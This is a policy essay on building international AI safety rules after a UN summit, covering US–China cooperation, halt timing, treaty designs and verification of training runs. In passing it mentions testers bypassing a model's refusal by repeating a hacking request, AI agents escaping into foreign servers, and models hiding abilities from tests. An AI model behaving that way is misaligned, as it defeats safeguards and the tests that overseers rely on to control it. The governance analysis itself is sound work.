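#### EU leaders in Dublin

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI at an informal meeting in Dublin, during Ireland's presidency of the Council of the EU. They heard from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, according to The Brussels Times. They will return to the subject on 5 February 2027.

Von der Leyen's account of the meeting focused on industry. She spoke of seven large computing centres, for which the EU is mobilising about €30 billion, and estimated that "tech sovereignty" needs at least €500 billion of investment. The Brussels Times does not mention the talks with laboratories on the pace of development that she had proposed in September, or any decision by the leaders on a UN framework.

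The Commission can take part in informal talks about a UN text without the member governments' agreement, but it would need the Council's authorisation to negotiate one for the EU. Approving the 2025 Paris statement took eleven weeks, so the governments would have to begin early in 2027 to have a common position by May.

#### The American–Chinese exchange

In September, the United States and China agreed to hold their next exchange on AI by November. The reports from Bridgetown give no sign that the exchange produced anything other governments could use. Even a private exchange could help the UN framework if the two sides agreed on which events count as high-risk and published the definition. Other countries could then use that definition in their own reports.

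#### The next Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office at the end of December, before his deadline expires. He said he would advise his successor to pay special attention to the control of AI, Mediafax reported. The General Assembly appoints the secretary-general on the Security Council's recommendation. Each permanent member can veto that recommendation, so the successor who takes office on 1 January 2027 must be acceptable to both the United States and China.

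A new Secretary-General may not want to begin with a project that the United States opposes, although Guterres also needed American consent to get the job and still proposed the framework. His successor will have to decide early whether to keep Gill's office working on it, because the staff who would support negotiations answer to the Secretary-General.

### From December 2026 to November 2027

The deadline is tight but not impossible for a voluntary text. Independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice in a little over nine months, although they had a law to interpret and the Commission's staff to help them. The General Assembly took eleven months just to agree on the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

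Guterres's record with deadlines is less encouraging. In 2023 he asked states to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning autonomous weapons. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, states extended their talks on these weapons until 2028, according to an Associated Press report cited by Berliner Zeitung.

| Date | Event | What has to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Meeting of the General Assembly | Who will lead the drafting, and whether the framework covers only civilian AI |
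| 5 February 2027 | EU leaders discuss AI again | Whether the EU will seek a common position, and what it wants from the text |
| May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York | Common terms for advanced models and serious incidents, and which tests to recommend |
| September 2027 | New session of the General Assembly | When the Assembly will decide the future of the panel and the Dialogue, and what role they have in the framework |
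| November 2027 | One year after Bridgetown | The final text, who provides oversight and who pays |

#### 15 December 2026: a mandate

The General Assembly's meeting on 15 December, three weeks after the summit, gives states an early chance to turn Guterres's request into a process of their own. They could submit a resolution that appoints two ambassadors to lead negotiations, as those of Spain and Costa Rica did for the resolution on the panel.

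The resolution would have to define which AI it covers. If states exclude military AI again, they still have to say what happens when an army uses a civilian model. They should also decide whether the framework covers all AI systems or only the most capable ones. A text covering every system would help with medical chatbots but might contain little on escaped agents.

Even without a formal mandate, a group of interested states could write a draft and bring it to New York in May. But governments that had no part in writing it would have an easy reason to reject it.

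#### May 2027: common terms

The Dialogue lasts at most two days, which is too short to draft anything. Its co-chairs will have to consult governments beforehand on the "common understandings" the Assembly asked them to produce. These are meant to cover priorities for AI governance in general, so supporters of the framework would need to get its basic terms included.

Defining "serious incident" is probably the best place to start. Diplomats could work from the wording of the Paris Call and the categories in the EU's Code, and decide whether to include an escape that caused no damage. They would then have to agree on who reports an incident. If an American company's agent enters a server in Kenya, the company, the US government or the Kenyan government might be the first to know.

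A list of recommended tests is harder, because tests become outdated quickly. States could ask the network of safety institutes to maintain the list instead of writing it into the framework. China does not belong to the network, so states would also need a way for Chinese specialists to contribute.

#### November 2027: oversight and money

After May, governments will have about six months to finish the text. A framework that relied on the panel for evidence or on the Dialogue for regular meetings would be weaker if the Assembly ended either of them in the session that begins in September.

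States can leave some details of testing for later, but by November they need to name an independent overseer and say what happens when a developer refuses it access. If the only consequence is that the overseer publishes the refusal, governments could at least consider that when deciding whether to buy the model.

Poorer countries will need to know by then whether the capacity fund has any money. A government with no incident response team cannot do much with a common reporting form, and it may not support the framework without help implementing it.

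## Whether China should be included and whether the UN should lead

Guterres's proposal for a framework by November 2027 assumes that China will take part in rules for frontier AI and that the UN will organise them. A government can accept one idea without the other. Every UN process includes China, which is a member state with a veto in the Security Council. But the United States can deal with China directly, as it did over the incident channel in September 2026.

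American officials tend to treat China's inclusion and the UN's leadership as a single question. When the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel in February 2026, the US representative, Lauren Lovelace, said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to an Associated Press story published by WTOP News. She said it would work with "like-minded nations" instead. This is partly an objection to China's place in the UN, and it is not a reason to reject an agreement that the United States negotiates directly with China.

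### Why a rule without China leaves the risk in place

A group of countries could forbid its companies to release any model that can shut down a power grid without human help. But if a Chinese company published the weights of an equally capable model six months later, the grids would be as exposed as if there had been no ban, unless their operators had used the six months to secure them. Safeguards in the published model would not help much. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task in 2026 tests, but the testers got round this by repeating the request.

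*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, adds two arguments for international rules over domestic ones. Checking compliance will probably require cooperation between countries because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, and competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. Both arguments apply especially to China. A group that excluded China would have to guess at its progress from outside, and members would have a reason to neglect safety whenever they thought China was catching up. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres made a similar point in September 2026, warning that voluntary pauses would not work if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied.

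The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger, calling the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A lead lets defenders find and repair flaws first, but it does not take a Chinese model out of circulation once people have downloaded it.

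### Why some governments would start without China

Smaller groups can usually agree faster, but this is a stronger reason to avoid inviting 190 governments than to exclude China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also favours a small number of parties, for speed and flexibility, but makes China one of the first two.

A more specific worry is that sharing safety tests could leak dangerous information. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains questions and reference answers, which show readers which steps specialists consider difficult. A hacking test may include software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. General safety research is less sensitive, and US and Chinese researchers already work on it together. They collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, including on AI safety,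 according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), although most American work on AI safety has no foreign co-author.

Supporters of a smaller group also expect stronger terms, since China could not weaken them. A rough test of this, based on the texts signed so far, is at the end of this section.

### How much time a halt without China would buy

Suppose a group without China agrees to stop developing more capable models once one of its companies reaches a certain capability threshold. If Chinese developers are L months behind and keep their pace, one of them will reach the same threshold L months later, so the halt would delay development beyond it by about L months.

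Two estimates roughly indicate L, but both compare downloadable models with closed ones, so they only approximate the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best downloadable models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. AISI found in July that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. With these figures, the halt that began on 1 March would gain time until some point between July and October.

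Downloadable models are a reasonable stand-in for the models that Chinese companies have released. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's downloadable Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through the company's service, scored 149.1, a difference well within the margin of error. But the comparison cannot cover unreleased models from either China or the United States. Epoch AI also compares the two countries' models directly, and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

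AISI's figure covers only hacking and rests mainly on 70 short tasks. The seven-month figure came from longer simulated attacks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because there were few of them. AISI also warns that the result does not predict whether downloadable models will match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. A later test points to a somewhat longer lag, with Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* putting GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking in October.

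Other measures disagree more sharply. Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). This does not contradict Epoch AI's finding, because a small difference in scores can still take months to close. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot practise on, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost half. The estimated gap also depends on how it is calculated. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that because companies release models at intervals, an analyst has to compare a Chinese model with the next American one above it, the next one below it, or a smooth curve drawn through them all.

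There is a further difficulty in using any of these numbers for L. A measured lag looks back, at how long ago the leaders stood where the followers are now. A halt depends on how long the followers need to reach the point where the leaders stopped. The two are equal only if progress is steady. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponded to a gap of 8 points on its index. If downloadable models gained 15 points a year, which is roughly the frontier's recent pace, closing the gap would take

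8 ÷ 15 × 12 ≈ 6.4 months.

The followers might also slow down after a halt, because they learn from the leaders' publications and model outputs. If someone stole the leading model, L would fall to almost nothing.

Four to seven months is enough time to repair much software and test a model thoroughly, but probably not to work out how to control highly autonomous systems, for which the UN panel found no reliable methods. When that time ran out, the group would have to resume development or watch China overtake it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) therefore recommends deciding in advance what would be sufficient for development to continue, beginning with a survey of American and Chinese experts on the risks and the most promising remedies.

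If China joined the halt, L would become the lag of the strongest developer still outside it. L would probably be longer then, since few frontier developers are based outside the two countries. Outsiders could still start from the best weights already published, so the agreement would have to stop further releases.

### What the UN can add, and what it lacks

The Geneva Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries, by Stokel-Walker's count. The Pakistani digital-rights lawyer Nighat Dad told him that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them. She wants the UN to make sure other countries have a say.

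This legitimacy has practical uses. An escaped AI agent can enter a server in any country, and officials there are more likely to report it if their government helped design the reporting form. Chips also pass through many countries that have no frontier developer, and a scheme to track them needs those countries' customs records. Friederike Schüür, the Ada Lovelace Institute researcher, wants to limit the UN to tasks that national or regional bodies cannot do. Incident reporting meets that condition, and so would setting a maximum size for training runs, but a limit on training runs would need the support of the United States and China, the two governments with the least need for the UN.

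*We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, proposes steps the UN could take at once, without a treaty. It could assemble a safety baseline from existing texts, such as the G7 code and the Seoul company commitments, and give the Scientific Panel a formal channel into the Dialogue before May 2027. A trust fund, like the one that supports the IPCC, could pay for poorer countries to attend. However, several of the existing texts are voluntary, and companies have followed them unevenly, so a baseline made from them would have the same weakness.

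The UN moves slowly. Tony Oweke, who helped to secure the panel and the Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that states can strengthen them only at the review in 2027 or 2028. The Security Council could act faster, but has not. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists its meetings on AI in July 2023, December 2024 and April 2025, none of which included a vote. Its September 2026 briefing did not include one either.

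Vetoes would also weaken later enforcement. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that in the nuclear regime, permanent members of the Security Council can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions. An AI inspectorate that reported violations to the Council would face this problem in nearly every important case, because the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, are both permanent members.

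The UN has few technical staff for this work, so a UN inspectorate would have to compete for experts with laboratories, safety institutes and the Commission's AI Office. Until it had hired enough staff, it would depend on national institutes to run the tests and explain the results.

A vote in November 2026 showed another drawback of working with every country. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to 72news' *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). In February only two states had voted against appointing the panel. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reported that a Russian diplomat blamed the opposition on Western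 resistance to passages about sharing technology and preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI. Some governments may have distrusted a text that Russia sponsored with Belarus and North Korea. Still, a UN treaty on frontier safety would attract similar demands for technology, because most members want access to AI more urgently than limits on it.

### Three designs

#### A UN agency

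To set up a UN agency, states would have to negotiate and ratify a founding treaty and pay for inspectors. The agency could offer every country the same definitions and the same right to ask questions. It would suit duties that need nearly universal membership, such as a lasting ban on a type of system. But it would be a poor first step, because the United States rejects it outright and the negotiations would probably take longer than several generations of models.

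#### A small group that opens later

Allied governments would agree on tests and limits among themselves and admit others once they met the conditions. Two export-control groups that started with a few countries have differed on admitting China. Seven countries, including the Soviet Union, started the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1970s, and China joined in 2004. The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. China applied to join in 2004, but the members have never admitted it.

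*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an American-led partnership in which allied governments and companies would develop frontier AI together. It says adversaries are unlikely to be invited, because the partnership would prolong the restrictions that keep China from competing at the frontier. It still suggests that the partnership could reassure Beijing that it had no secret training runs, and could host inspections like those under the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow.

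A group of this kind is already forming, but its focus is supply chains. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that the Commission was expected to sign the following week. If governments use this group as the basis for safety rules, they will find it hard to admit China later, because limiting China's access to the technology is part of what unites its members.

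#### An American–Chinese agreement that others join

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes the most developed version. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each would keep its own means of checking the other. States with significant influence over AI development could join the council later.

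The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is an encouraging precedent. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished it in under two weeks, and more than 100 other states later joined. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty still greatly reduced fallout, because the countries that had tested most stopped. But it needed no inspectors, since governments could detect atmospheric explosions from abroad, whereas nobody can detect a training run that way.

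This design covers the most developers with the fewest signatures, but other countries would have to accept rules they did not write. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have leverage because they supply equipment or chips that both powers need, and so does the EU, which can close its market to a model. They could reasonably ask for seats on the council in return for helping with verification.

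The main obstacle is a lack of political will. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi asked for coordination on safety while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Yet Bessent said before the meeting that the two governments were also due to discuss how to share methods of testing advanced systems. For limits on the most capable models, an agreement between the United States and China still best matches where the developers are. The UN could define a reportable incident and, later, provide a treaty that other states could join.

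### What inspectors could check

#### Data centres

Large data centres are the easiest to inspect. Inspectors can count the chips, identify their type and compare both with suppliers' records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds the use of cameras, which many data centres already have, and checks of building plans for hidden rooms, a practice borrowed from the IAEA. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that some sites would need no further attention because they have too few chips, or the wrong type, for a large training run.

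An advanced chip performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of this capacity. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, while 1,000 chips would need more than nine months. An inspector could therefore worry less about a site with 1,000 chips. But ten such sites, linked efficiently, would also finish in about 29 days. Both papers describe this kind of distributed training as a serious problem for inspections. Whistleblowers would still help, as would records that track each chip from the factory to its user.

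#### Training runs

At a large site, the inspector must know what the chips are doing. The same machines can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and switching them off would be expensive. A developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training and let an inspector repeat a few randomly chosen stretches to check whether the results match the record. Cryptographic methods might let the developer prove that a run stayed below a limit without revealing the data or code, but they are still hard to apply to the largest runs. Inspectors can also look for implausible explanations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a large AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

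#### Test results

A test result is useful only if the tested model is the one in use. Inspectors can confirm this by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights, provided they can also take fingerprints on the machines that serve customers. The test would have to keep some questions secret from the developer without revealing the weights to the inspectors. A sealed computer that neither side controls alone could do both, though each government would first want to take it apart to inspect it. Even a properly run test can miss an ability that the model hides.

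Other governments can test published Chinese models without China's cooperation. British and American institutes jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found it well below the latest frontier models on hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). China cannot examine closed American models in the same way, so it would gain more from an exchange of test results, which gives Washington something to offer in return for access to data centres.

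#### What is feasible now

Governments could begin by counting chips at declared sites, checking suppliers' records, testing published models and comparing their testing methods, all of which they can already do. They could not yet reliably rule out a secret training run spread over many small sites. Nuclear inspection has never relied on technical methods alone either. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* notes that the IAEA relied partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to uncover Iraq's and Iran's programmes.

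To verify a limit on training, inspectors would need the same from both powers:

- a list of all large data centres, including foreign ones where their companies rent capacity
- delivery records for advanced chips
- entry at short notice, with permission to leave sealed instruments behind
- protection for employees who talk to them
- exemptions from export-control and data laws that would otherwise forbid the exchange

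The Straits Times reported that on 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. A Chinese company may therefore fear losing such a site if it declares it to inspectors. Under an agreement, the United States would probably have to promise not to use declarations to enforce its chip controls, which it would find difficult to do.

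### What both powers have backed

This table lists the main international texts and arrangements since 2023. "EU" means the Commission or the EU as a body, which has no vote in the General Assembly.

| Text or arrangement | United States | China | EU | Degree of coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code (October 2023) | Yes | Not in the G7 | Yes | Common standards, voluntary |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared science |
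| Bletchley testing statement (November 2023) | Yes | Not invited | Yes | Common tests, planned |
| UN resolution 78/265 (March 2024) | Yes | Yes | No vote | None; encourages testing |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (May 2024) | Yes | No | Yes | Common tests, promised |
| UN resolution 78/311 (July 2024) | Yes | Yes | No vote | None; capacity building |
| Global Digital Compact (September 2024) | Yes | Yes | No vote | Shared science |
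| Lima statements on nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Yes | Yes | Not a party | A limit, neither binding nor verified |
| Paris statement (February 2025) | No | Yes | Yes | Shared science, through support for the UN panel |
| UN resolution 79/325 (August 2025) | Did not ask for a vote | Yes | No vote | Shared science |
| New Delhi Declaration (February 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| WAICO agreement (July 2026) | No | Yes | No | None known on frontier safety |
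| Call for Control (September 2026) | No | No | Yes | Verification, requested |
| Trump–Xi incident channel (September 2026) | Yes | Yes | Not a party | Incident reporting, agreed |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | No | No | Not named as a signatory | Common tests and incident reporting, voluntary |
| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | Yes | No | Expected to sign | None on frontier safety |
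| Shenzhen understanding on military AI (November 2026) | Yes | Yes | Not a party | A limit, with no known verification |

Participation is also patchy outside these three. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* cites a survey of 40 countries in which only six had signed all five main declarations on AI safety.

A duty is checkable if a text specifies who must do what and when, and others can find out whether they did it. No published text that both powers back contains a checkable duty concerning frontier models. The clearest deadlines are in resolution 79/325, which requires the panel to report every year and the Dialogue to meet in Geneva and New York. Those duties are checkable, but they apply to UN bodies, not to developers or the governments that host them.

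The United States and China have agreed on two specific limits. The Lima agreement covered the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen and agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But neither government can see inside the other's chain of command to check whether a person made a decision or merely approved a machine's proposal.

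Leaving China out has produced somewhat stronger wording. The testing statement, the Seoul ministers' text and the Hiroshima code all include common tests or standards, at least as plans. But none of them gives a government a duty that another government can check, so excluding China did not produce the strong terms that China's critics hoped for. Governments have imposed checkable duties on developers through their own laws, above all the AI Act. The Paris Call and the Call for Control lacked both the United States and China, so they do not show what excluding China alone can achieve.

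The incident channel could come closest to a duty that the two powers can check each other on. It was not yet operational in mid-November, and the two sides still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). If they write down which events they must report and how quickly, a government that finds the other's AI agent in its own networks could check whether it was warned as required. It would still not learn of an escape that the other country's laboratory contained and kept quiet.
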